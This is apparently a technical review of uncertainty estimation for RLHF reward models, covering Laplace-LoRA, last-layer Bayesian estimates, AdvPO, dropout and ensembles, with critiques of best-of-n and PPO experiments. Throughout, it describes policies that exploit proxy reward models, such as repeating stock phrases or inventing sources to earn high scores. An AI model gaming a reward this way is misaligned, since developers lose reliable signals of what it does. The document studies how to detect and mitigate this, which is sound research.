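Laplace over all the adapters was far better calibrated than the alternatives, but its calibration still worsened with the shift. Its calibration error was 6.4% on new OpenBookQA questions and 24.7% on law questions. It answered 37% of the law questions correctly, so its average confidence on them would be near 62% if it was overconfident throughout. Its uncertainty grew too little to match the drop in accuracy.

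The advantage was smaller when Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data to decide when to stop training and to tune each method. Temperature scaling then had an error of 22.7% on law questions, compared with 23.9% for Laplace over all adapters and 15.7% for Laplace over the output layer. On the harder science questions, Laplace over all adapters was still the best of the three, at 5.5%. Developers of reward models usually have held-out comparisons, so this setting is probably closer to theirs.

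### The best-of-n experiment with a reward model

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that they trained by reinforcement learning against a single proxy reward model. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy repeated phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The proxy model gave this answer a reward of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9.

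They tested their remedy in the best-of-n setup of Coste and colleagues, with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. For the proxy, they fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with rank-8 adapters, then computed the Laplace posterior.

They again drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 instructions, so $n$ ran up to 12,500, or 8.4 nats. For each $n$, they averaged the reward over every possible set of $n$ responses from the pool. This averaging gives smooth curves, but at $n = 12{,}500$ there is only one set per instruction, so the end of each curve depends on 1,000 selected responses.

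They tried two penalized scores,

$$r - k\sqrt{v} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r - kv,$$

with $k$ equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10 in the main tests and up to 30 in additional ones. The baselines were the single reward model and the average of several models trained with different starting weights and data orders. They also combined the methods by giving each of the $M$ ensemble members its own Laplace variance $v_i$. Assuming independent errors, they took the variance of the average score to be $\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i v_i$.

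| Reward model | Score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single | $r$ | Rose at first, then fell at large $n$ |
| Single with Laplace | $r$ minus penalty | Considerably better than the single model |
| Ensemble | $\bar r$ | Significantly better than the single model |
| Ensemble with Laplace | $\bar r$ minus penalty | Better than the ensemble alone |

The paper reports these results as curves and in words, so the exact gains are hard to state. It doesn't give the number of ensemble members.

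The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at small $n$. The standard-deviation penalty lost more gold reward at the largest values of $k$, but the two penalties differ in strength at the same $k$. If the variance $v$ is 0.04, a $k$ of 10 subtracts 2 from the reward under the standard-deviation penalty and only 0.4 under the variance penalty. One theoretical reason to prefer the variance penalty is that a Laplace posterior is Gaussian, and Hahami and colleagues' formula reduces to a variance penalty in the Gaussian case.

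Yang and colleagues compute the variance of each response's own reward, which includes uncertainty about the arbitrary constant. If that uncertainty adds the same amount to the variance of every response to a prompt, it doesn't affect a variance penalty, but it weakens a standard-deviation penalty, as in the earlier example with constants.

### What explains the improvement

Comparing a single reward model with and without Laplace isolates the effect of the penalty better than most ensemble experiments do. Laplace-LoRA leaves the reward $r$ unchanged, so the improvement can't come from a better average. But the penalty could help even if the variance carried no information beyond the score.

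In the output layer, a response with unusually large features can have both an extreme score and a high variance. If the variance mainly rises with the score, the penalty may simply steer selection away from the highest scores, much as a smaller $n$ would. This would also make the penalty grow at large $n$, which Yang and colleagues regard as a promising sign that the variance detects unfamiliar responses. A useful control would replace each response's variance with the average variance of responses that have about the same score. If the penalty then worked equally well, the variance would not be identifying which high scores were wrong.

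The baseline ensemble used only its average score, so the experiment doesn't compare a Laplace penalty with a penalty on disagreement among ensemble members. It also doesn't directly compare the single Laplace model with the ensemble, although the paper claims in its conclusion to improve on both baselines.

The combined method also ignores disagreement among the ensemble members. If each of five members has a Laplace variance of 0.2, the formula gives their average a variance of 0.04, whether their scores are identical or far apart. If the five Gaussians are instead treated as a mixture, the total variance is the average Laplace variance plus the variance of the members' scores. The total would be 0.2 when all five scores agree and 1.2 when the scores have a variance of 1. Because the mixture includes both sources of uncertainty, it might improve on the combination that Yang and colleagues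 tested.

The paper does not report whether variance predicts error, which is the most direct test missing from it. All 12.5 million responses could have a proxy score, a variance and a gold score, so the same data would have allowed a comparison of variance with squared error, both for random responses and for those that best-of-n selects. The paper also does not report the reward model's calibration error.

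The shift was also limited. The test instructions came from the same collection as the training instructions, and the proxy had been trained on responses from the same policy that supplied the test responses. The selected responses were unusual only because they had high scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about new subjects or a changed policy. The proxy's labels came from a gold model rather than human raters, and no larger proxy was tested. The paper states in its conclusion that the method also achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but presents no results to support this.

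### Other solutions that fit the data

A Gaussian centred on one set of trained weights can miss other weights that explain the comparisons equally well. How serious this is depends on whether flat directions in the loss connect those weights to the first set.

Suppose the reward is $w_1$ times a response's length plus $w_2$ times its politeness, and the two responses in each training pair differ as much in length as in politeness. The comparisons then determine only $w_1 + w_2$. If this sum is 2, ordinary training with a little weight decay gives $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, but raters might care only about length (weights of 2 and 0) or only about politeness (0 and 2). The Gaussian covers both possibilities because the loss is flat along the line between them. With a prior variance of 1, each is about 1.4 standard deviations from the trained weights. If a new response is 3 units longer than another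 and equally polite, its predicted advantage is 3, with a standard deviation of at least 2.1. The length-only weights would predict 6, and the politeness-only weights 0.

In a deep network, another solution may compute different features and be separated from the trained weights by a region of high loss. The linearized model may be unable to represent that solution, because it can only produce rewards that combine the gradients at the trained weights. An ensemble may find such a solution if its members get far enough apart.

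A LoRA model has infinitely many weight settings that give every response the same reward, because replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$, for any invertible matrix $R$, leaves their product unchanged. The Gaussian loses nothing by omitting the distant ones. Omitting a setting matters only if it gives new responses different rewards from the settings the Gaussian covers.

In the 2023 tests above, Laplace over all adapters was much better calibrated than an ensemble of three separately trained adapters, so the available evidence doesn't show that a single Gaussian is always worse than an ensemble. But the comparison measured the calibration of predicted probabilities, and lower confidence in general could explain part of the difference.

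*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) offers a closer test with small reward models for simulated control tasks. Each model had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 60 comparisons. After every comparison, the paper's method updates a single Gaussian over only 200 directions in weight space, chosen from the path the weights took during a short initial training run. The paper compares this method with dropout, a Laplace approximation, an ensemble of five, and sampling only the last layer's weights.

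The study measured calibration on one task, where its Gaussian had the lowest expected calibration error. Only the ensemble had a lower Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes). Across all 12 tasks, the Gaussian predicted held-out choices at least as well as the other methods. So one Gaussian can be competitive when the reward model is small and the new pairs resemble the old ones, but the study doesn't test calibration under shift.

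Zhou and Biyik warn that a single Gaussian may be inadequate when annotators have different preferences. In a test with labels from several human annotators, no method predicted the choices well, including the ensemble, which isn't restricted to one Gaussian. The test therefore doesn't show that the Gaussian caused the poor predictions.

### The frozen backbone and the cost of local uncertainty

Every reward function drawn from a Laplace-LoRA posterior uses the same pretrained matrices $W_0$. The adapters are more flexible than a new output layer alone because they can change how every adapted layer processes a response. But if the backbone represents two responses in almost the same way at every layer, their rewards have almost the same gradient with respect to the adapter weights, so the difference between the rewards has almost no variance. Drawing more samples from the posterior can't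 reveal a mistake that comes from the backbone, just as adding ensemble members can't.

Adapters may reduce the dependence on the starting model's quality without removing it. *RewardUQ* found that this dependence was weaker for ensembles of LoRA adapters than for methods that froze the backbone and trained only output layers, but it didn't test Laplace over adapters. Adapters also can't correct errors in the comparisons, and more data from the same raters will only narrow the posterior around those errors.

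The main reply to both objections is that a local Gaussian can still give high uncertainty far from the training data, because weights that the preference comparisons didn't constrain keep their prior variance. Laplace-LoRA can therefore estimate uncertainty without measuring disagreement between several solutions. However, unusual text can still produce gradients similar to those of familiar text, in which case the estimated uncertainty doesn't rise.

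The Laplace approximation also adds little overhead to training. In the 2023 experiments, memory use rose by about 1% to 5%. Computing the curvature ten times during fine-tuning added between 2% and 14% to the running time, and a developer needs to compute it only once. Scoring takes more compute because each response needs a backward pass, which is typically equivalent to one or two forward passes. Laplace would still need less compute than a full ensemble of five for both training and scoring.

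### Variational adapters and later reward models

Variational methods learn the spread of the weights during fine-tuning instead of calculating it afterwards. They choose a simple family of distributions $q$ and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The first term favours weights that explain the data, while the second penalises $q$ for being narrower than the data justify. Unlike a Laplace approximation, this objective can move the centre of $q$ towards weights whose neighbours also fit well. A single Gaussian $q$ can still miss distant solutions.

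Recent designs reduce the number of uncertain weights. *C-LoRA* (2025) inserts a small square matrix between $B$ and $A$ and treats only that matrix as random. At rank 8, this matrix has 64 entries regardless of the layer's width. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) learns the probability that each of the adapter's rank-one components is switched on. Eight components allow 256 combinations. These need not be close together in weight space, but they all share the same backbone and the same eight learned directions.

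*BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise to $A$ and uses a small network to set the noise scale for each input, and C-LoRA also makes its distribution depend on the input. This dependence could be a weakness under shift. The training data contain no information about how much noise to add to unfamiliar text, so the small network's estimate may be wrong on the same inputs where the reward is wrong. In Laplace-LoRA, the variance at least has a fixed relation to the directions that the comparisons constrained.

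Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that a probabilistic adapter cut expected calibration error by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the usual training resources. They tested it on commonsense reasoning, language modelling and mathematics, but didn't optimize a policy against the model's scores, so it's unclear whether a reward model with such an adapter would resist overoptimization.

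Variational reward models that place the uncertainty outside the adapter weights have had some success. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, represent the reward through sparse, non-negative hidden factors that a network infers for each response. They report less overoptimization and greater robustness under distribution shift. The sparsity is also meant to suppress misleading features such as length, so the improvement may come from a better reward as well as from better uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward itself as uncertain and updates its distribution from a few demonstrations at test time. That could help with a new subject or group of users if suitable demonstrations are available.

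## Uncertainty from the last layer

A Laplace approximation over adapters needs a backward pass for every response. Treating only the last layer as uncertain avoids this, which helps in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps generating new responses. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) applied such an estimate to a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The average uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew, and policies trained using the estimate outperformed those trained with ordinary PPO. But the estimate uses only the backbone's features, so it can't flag a bad response whose features resemble those in the training data.

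### The formula and its assumptions

The reward is again $r(x,y) = w^\top\phi(x,y)$, with features $\phi$ from the backbone and weights $w$ in the final layer. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the reward's error that holds with a chosen probability:

$$|r^*(x,y) - r(x,y)| \le b\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi} + \text{const}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i^+\phi_i^{+\top} + \phi_i^-\phi_i^{-\top}\big).$$

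Here $r^*$ is the true reward, and $\phi_i^+$ and $\phi_i^-$ are the features of the two responses in training pair $i$. The number $\lambda$ acts as a prior precision, and $b$ grows with the chosen probability. The stated uncertainty is $b$ times the square-root term. It is small when a response's features resemble those in the training data and large when they point in a new direction.

The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how similar the gradients of different inputs are. In that limit, a network trains as if it were linear in its weights. The true reward is then a linear function of the learned features plus a remainder, which reflects the gap between the backbone's starting weights and the ideal ones. The constant is an upper bound on this remainder. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare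 responses, because it is the same for every response. But the remainder varies between responses, so the stated uncertainty omits errors from the features.

A separate problem is that the matrix $M$ adds up the features of individual responses, while comparisons provide information only about differences. The proof uses a result for models in which each observation depends on a single feature vector. With comparisons, this step of the proof can fail in any direction where the responses' features are large but never differ within a pair.

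### A two-feature example

Suppose the first feature is 1 if a response cites sources and the second is 1 if it is in English, and both are 0 otherwise. The prior precision is 1. In each of 100 training pairs, the responses differ only in the first feature, and the raters split evenly. The fitted probability is therefore 50%, so each pair adds 0.25 to the curvature, for a total of 25. The last-layer formula derived earlier gives the reward difference a variance of 1/26, or about 0.04, when two responses differ only in the first feature, and a variance of 1 when they differ only in the second. The larger variance is reasonable because no rater compared an English response with one in another language.

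If all 200 responses were in English, Zhang and colleagues' matrix (with $\lambda = b = 1$) would give variances of about 0.02 for the first feature and 0.01 for the second, which indicates English. The English feature would have the lower variance even though the comparisons contain no information about its value, and changing $b$ can't correct this order. If all the responses were in another language, the second feature would be 0 and the variances would be 0.01 and 1. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by building its matrix from feature differences.

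### How the policy objective uses the uncertainty

The paper's training method, AdvPO, compares the policy's responses with reference responses to the same prompts. It maximizes the policy's lead under the least favourable weights that lie close enough to the fitted weights $\hat w$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{(w-\hat w)^\top M (w-\hat w)\,\le\, b^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w^\top\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[w^\top\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

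Let $g$ be the policy's average features minus the average features of the references. The least favourable lead has a closed form:

$$\hat w^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

The ensemble and Laplace penalties apply to each response separately, while AdvPO's penalty applies to the policy's average. Suppose half of the policy's responses exceed the references by 1 in an unfamiliar feature and the other half fall short by 1. The average difference is zero, so AdvPO applies no penalty, while a per-response penalty would lower the scores of both halves. If the reward is linear in the features, no penalty is needed, because an error in the feature's weight raises the scores of one half by exactly as much as it lowers the scores of the other. If the reward isn't linear, the errors may not cancel, and AdvPO would still apply no penalty.

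Zhang and colleagues prove that the averaged penalty is never larger than the average of the per-response penalties. The subtraction also removes features that depend only on the prompt, so the arbitrary constant doesn't affect AdvPO's penalty.

Theory doesn't supply a usable value for $b$, so the team tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for $b^2$. They kept the one that stabilized the uncertainty late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. The experiments therefore don't test whether the intervals have the right width.

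### Whether uncertainty rises as the rewards diverge

The first experiment used a gold reward on two datasets, Anthropic HH (about 170,000 pairs of assistant replies) and TL;DR (Reddit summaries). The gold models had 13 billion parameters, and the proxy and policy were 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Zhang and colleagues drew the training labels from the gold models' probabilities and randomly mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty to provoke severe overoptimization.

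Every 10 steps, they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and three measures of uncertainty. The measures were the last-layer estimate, the disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models, and the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as the proxy. The published version of the paper, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, gives each measure's correlation with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

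| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Three 7-billion models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3-billion models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The last-layer estimate followed the gap at least as well as the larger ensemble, with a fraction of the computing resources. Even with five small models instead of three, disagreement did not rise consistently with the gap on TL;DR. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the size of the reward models matters more than their number. The ensemble of small models may also have been at a disadvantage because it apparently had to predict the errors of a model that wasn't a member, since the paper plots the rewards of only one proxy per dataset.

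Correlations this high almost certainly come from averages over many responses. For single responses with Gaussian errors, even exact standard deviations would have a correlation of at most 0.8 with the absolute error. The gap between the rewards grows during PPO, so any other quantity that grows steadily, such as the KL divergence or the step number, would also correlate strongly with it. The result supports using average uncertainty as a warning during training, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty identifies the overrated responses. One could test this by correlating uncertainty with error among responses from the same training step.

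A Gaussian process on the same features, built from 2,000 training examples, worked about as well on Anthropic HH. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500 even though the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, a false alarm that did not occur with the last-layer estimate.

### Whether the resulting policy is better

In the gold-reward experiment, gold reward declined under PPO but not under AdvPO, and AdvPO's average uncertainty stayed stable. However, AdvPO's KL divergence also stayed small, while PPO had no KL penalty. An ordinary KL penalty might have prevented some of the decline.

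The team then trained reward models on the original human preferences and ran PPO and AdvPO with the same KL coefficient, 0.05. They compared the policies' responses to 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. When its two judgments conflicted or it rated the pair a tie, three people voted. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses for the first policy named; the remainder are ties.

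| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty per response vs PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with references | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |
| AdvPO vs penalty from three 7-billion models | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |

Much of AdvPO's large gain on TL;DR comes from the references. AdvPO led PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO used the same references. Comparing the methods when both use references best isolates the effect of uncertainty. Neither of the two results from this comparison is statistically significant alone, but pooled they amount to about 126 wins and 89 losses, which would be unlikely by chance.

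The choice of checkpoint may explain part of this lead. For PPO, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which favours overoptimized policies if that reward comes from the proxy. For AdvPO, they required a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Applying the same rule to PPO would show whether AdvPO's objective improves on early stopping alone.

The experiments also don't show whether the last-layer estimate is better than an ensemble of equally large models. AdvPO beat the 7-billion-parameter ensemble, but that ensemble used no references and applied its penalty to each response. When both methods used per-response penalties, the last-layer estimate beat only the ensemble of smaller models.

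### What the features leave out

In the example, the policy might start inventing its sources. If the backbone represents only the presence of citations, an answer with invented sources has the same features as an answer with real ones. The predicted reward difference and its variance are then both zero, regardless of the prior or the number of comparisons. An answer with invented sources differs from an English answer without citations by 1 in the first feature, which gives the predicted reward difference a variance of 0.04. If careful raters would score the answer with invented sources 3 points below the one without citations, the prediction is off by about 15 standard deviations.

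A third feature that recorded whether the sources exist would solve the problem, even if it had never varied within a training pair. Its weight would keep its prior variance of 1, raising the total variance to 1.04. But if the raters never saw invented sources, nothing in their comparisons trained the backbone to keep that feature.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this loss feature collapse. A network trained to distinguish classes can discard much of its input, and unfamiliar inputs may then receive the features of familiar ones. Collapse is less of a problem when optimization pushes a familiar feature to extreme values. A ten-unit difference in the first feature would have a standard deviation of about 2, so the last layer's uncertainty can reveal extrapolation along features it has.

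Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model's features are general enough for this purpose, because pretraining covers so much text and only the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining just the last layer made networks much less reliant on misleading cues, which shows that the features contained the information needed in those cases. But reward-model training usually updates the backbone too, which can weaken features that don't help predict the raters' choices. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen backbone did much better when that backbone had already been trained as a reward model, so the quality of the features matters.

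### Features that preserve distances

One remedy is to train the backbone so that different inputs keep different features. For inputs $s$ and $s'$ at distance $d(s,s')$, the requirement is

$$L_1\, d(s,s') \le \|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\| \le L_2\, d(s,s'),$$

with $L_1$ above zero. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

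The spectral-normalized Gaussian process, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), aims for this with two changes to an ordinary network. The first, spectral normalization, limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. In a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input, it also limits how much distances can shrink. If the correction changes distances by at most a fraction $c$, the layer preserves at least $1-c$ of each distance. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$, a 30-layer network is guaranteed to preserve only about a billionth of the original distance.

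The other change replaces the linear output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance depends on distance from the training features. With one exactly known training point and a common kernel of length scale $\ell$, the variance is zero at that point, 63% of the prior variance at distance $\ell$ and 98% at $2\ell$. This adds little computation per prediction. But *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the Gaussian process alone isn't enough, because two inputs with the same features are at distance zero.

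Most of the evidence comes from images. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped in an ordinary network but not in one with constrained features. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) also found that such constraints reduced collapse, but attributed most of the benefit to the residual connections. Language models already have these, so adding the constraint might help them less. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Forcing a digit classifier to keep colour information made it less accurate on unfamiliar images, because colour became a misleading cue.

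For text, it is also unclear which distance the features should preserve. Adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while barely changing its wording, and a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original. Features that preserve word-level distances could therefore produce high uncertainty about harmless paraphrases and low uncertainty about a serious error.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take nearly the opposite approach with reward models. They compress the features to remove information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They then measure each response's Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses, which has the form

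$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $h$ is the compressed feature vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for the starting policy. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were clear outliers, while normal responses from the trained policies stayed close to the starting distribution. Penalizing the distance during reinforcement learning improved the policies.

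This is encouraging evidence that reward models' features often reflect overoptimization. However, the distance is measured from the starting policy's responses, not from the responses raters compared, so a response can be close to the centre even if raters never judged anything like it. Compression could also remove information that was irrelevant in the training data but is needed to tell that a new response is bad, such as whether a cited source exists.

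### Small networks trained to express uncertainty

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, and each value of $z$ selects a different reward function $r(x,y\mid z)$. The variance over $z$ is the uncertainty. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) trains all these functions on the same comparisons by minimizing

$$\lambda\|\theta-\tilde\theta\| + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta\mid z)\big],$$

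where $\mathcal{L}$ is the comparison loss and $\tilde\theta$ is the random starting value of the weights. The first term keeps the functions from becoming too similar, as in the ensembles that pull each member towards its own starting values.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a larger version, which adds 100 pairs of small networks to the output layer of a reward model with about nine billion parameters. In each pair, one network represents a draw from the prior and the other learns from the data. Index 0 gives the ordinary reward, and indices 1 to 100 give the alternatives. The paper uses this design to choose which responses people should compare.

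Unlike a single linear layer, these networks can represent curved reward functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. But if they read only the backbone's final features, they give the real and invented sources in the example the same score at each value of $z$. They can improve uncertainty estimates for combinations of known features but can't recover a feature that the backbone leaves out.

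### Recent reward models under optimization

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relates last-layer uncertainty to the direction of each training update. A small error in the last-layer weights may reverse the sign of a response's advantage (its reward minus the average for that prompt), which also reverses the update. Under a last-layer Laplace posterior, the probability of a sign reversal is $\Phi(-|A|/s)$, where $A$ is the advantage, $s$ is its posterior standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

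Suppose the raters in the two-feature example had favoured citations enough to give the first feature a weight of 0.5. A response that exceeds the average by 1 in that feature alone has an advantage of 0.5, with a 0.7% chance that the sign is wrong. If it also differs by 1 in the second feature, the advantage is the same but the chance rises to 31%. The paper's own method instead measures how far the weights must move, in any direction, to reverse the sign. That distance falls only from 0.50 to 0.35, because it doesn't depend on which directions the comparisons constrained.

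Other designs train the reward model to output a distribution. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) derives uncertainty from the overlap between predicted reward distributions, and reports less reward hacking when a policy is penalized for that uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict several quantiles of the reward and use them to form an interval. They apply conformal prediction, which sets the width so that the intervals cover a chosen share of scores in a held-out dataset. During reinforcement learning, responses with wide intervals have less influence on the policy. They report better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets.

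Conformal prediction guarantees the chosen coverage for any distribution of errors, provided that the new and held-out responses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Optimization breaks this assumption by favouring high-scoring responses, so restoring the guarantee would require labelling the optimized policy's responses or correcting for the shift.

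## Dropout and side-by-side comparisons

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained reward model and a few random masks, so it is among the least compute-intensive ways to estimate uncertainty, but the evidence for it is limited. In small reward models for simulated control, dropout predicted preferences much worse than an ensemble. In comparisons based on language models, its rank depends on the backbone, the dataset and the measure. None of these studies penalized a policy for dropout uncertainty, so they don't show whether doing so would reduce overoptimization.

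### Small reward models for control tasks

Of the side-by-side comparisons, Zhou and Biyik's has the best evidence on seed variation. They trained reward models for simulated robots on eight labelled pairs of movement clips, then added 60 more. Each method used its own uncertainty to choose which pair a simulated annotator should compare next. The main score was the log-likelihood of held-out comparisons, averaged over the run, so it favoured methods that learned quickly.

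Their own method, a Gaussian over 200 directions in weight space, beat dropout by 0.25, a Laplace approximation by 0.21 and an ensemble of five by 0.05. With 12 seeds, all three differences were highly significant. Its 0.01 lead over sampling the last layer's weights was not highly significant, but the Gaussian took 12 minutes and the sampler about 780.

A smaller experiment with three seeds varied the number of reward functions each method used. The table gives the final log-likelihood, with the standard deviation across seeds.

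| Reward functions | Gaussian over 200 directions | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 ± 0.04 | −0.52 ± 0.06 | −0.77 ± 0.02 |
| 30 | −0.27 ± 0.02 | −0.46 ± 0.10 | −0.70 ± 0.13 |
| 100 | −0.26 ± 0.02 | −0.31 ± 0.05 | −0.72 ± 0.17 |
| 150 | −0.22 ± 0.00 | −0.37 ± 0.07 | −0.63 ± 0.04 |

A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would score −0.69, so dropout did about as well as guessing. Drawing more masks made no clear difference, while the ensemble improved with more members.

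A low likelihood can result from poor predictions as well as poor uncertainty estimates. Zhou and Biyik dropped 30% of the units in layers of only 64, which may have damaged the predictions of a model trained on 68 comparisons. A more direct test of the uncertainty estimates is whether a method learns faster from comparisons it chooses than from random ones. Choosing raised the ensemble's score by 0.12, Laplace's by 0.04 and the last-layer sampler's by 0.03. Dropout's score fell by 0.02, which could be due to chance. The ensemble gained the most, even though the Gaussian predicted preferences better.

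The settings may have favoured the new method. Zhou and Biyik searched over its noise levels and found that its performance was sensitive to them, but they used the same dropout rate in every experiment. When they cut the other methods' training computation to match the Gaussian's, dropout, Laplace and the ensemble all failed to converge, while the last-layer sampler still worked. On three tasks with camera images and a pretrained image network, the ensemble performed about as well as the Gaussian, and dropout again did worse.

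Earlier studies of control tasks used dropout for the same purpose. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) compared last-layer dropout with an ensemble whose members differed only in their random seeds, which was enough to make their rewards diverse. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used either method to find the pairs with the most disagreement or the highest expected information gain. Choosing pairs this way depends only on how they rank by uncertainty, not on the size of the variance.

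Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the learned rewards. The policies performed similarly across all the methods, as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The large differences in likelihood therefore had little effect on the policies. But the policies learned from a fixed set of recorded movements, which limited how much they could exploit errors in the reward. Training also used each method's average reward, with no penalty for uncertainty.

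### Four methods on language-model backbones

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models. It trained the models on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The methods differed in more than their uncertainty estimates, as the table shows.

| Method | Part trained on comparisons | Reward functions | Settings searched | Largest backbone |
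|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-network ensemble | Output networks | 20 | 27 | 32 billion |
| LoRA ensemble | Adapters and output layers | 8 | 9 | 4 billion |
| Dropout | Whole language model | 20 | 27 | 4 billion |
| Bayesian last layer | One linear layer | Exact formula | 9 | 32 billion |

The Bayesian last layer had the best score in most settings, but the output-network ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. On general-purpose Qwen3 backbones, dropout and the LoRA ensemble outscored the two methods that kept the backbone frozen, which depend more on a backbone already trained as a reward model.

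Dropout's good results on general-purpose backbones may come mostly from how its reward model was built and trained, rather than from dropout itself. It was the only method whose reward came from the log-ratio of two language models, trained by direct preference optimization, and the only one that updated every weight. A fair test would apply dropout and the Bayesian last layer to the same features and the same fitted rewards.

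The search may also have stopped short of dropout's best settings. For all six backbones, dropout did best at the highest learning rate and the lowest KL coefficient tried. For four of the six, it also did best at the highest dropout rate tried, 10%. The same may be true of the output networks, which also did best at their highest learning rate.

All four methods were about equally well calibrated, partly because of how *RewardUQ* selected settings. It considered only those with a calibration error below 0.05 on validation data, then picked the one with the best ranking score. This limit didn't guarantee good calibration on RewardBench, where the error of the output-network ensemble's probability bounds rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter backbone.

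### How the ranking score affects the winner

*RewardUQ*'s ranking score has a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{C_T}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{C_F}{F+\alpha T}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, only the shares of confident predictions matter. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy matters too, because the score is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident wrong ones, divided by the number of all predictions. The study used $\alpha = 0.2$.

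Suppose model A is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. It is confident on 560 of those 800 and on 80 of its 200 mistakes. Model B is right on 700 pairs. It is confident on 420 of those 700 and on 60 of its 300 mistakes.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

B's uncertainty estimates are better at identifying its errors, but A performs better at any $\alpha$ above about 0.13 because it makes fewer errors. A developer who wants to penalize uncertain rewards might prefer B.

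The score also depends on the width of the intervals. *RewardUQ* extends each interval two standard deviations on either side of the reward for dropout and the output-network ensemble, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian last layer. If two rewards differ by 1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.3, the wider intervals overlap and the narrower ones don't, so the prediction counts as confident only under the smaller multiplier. Plotting each method's score over a range of multipliers would show whether this choice changes which method scores best.

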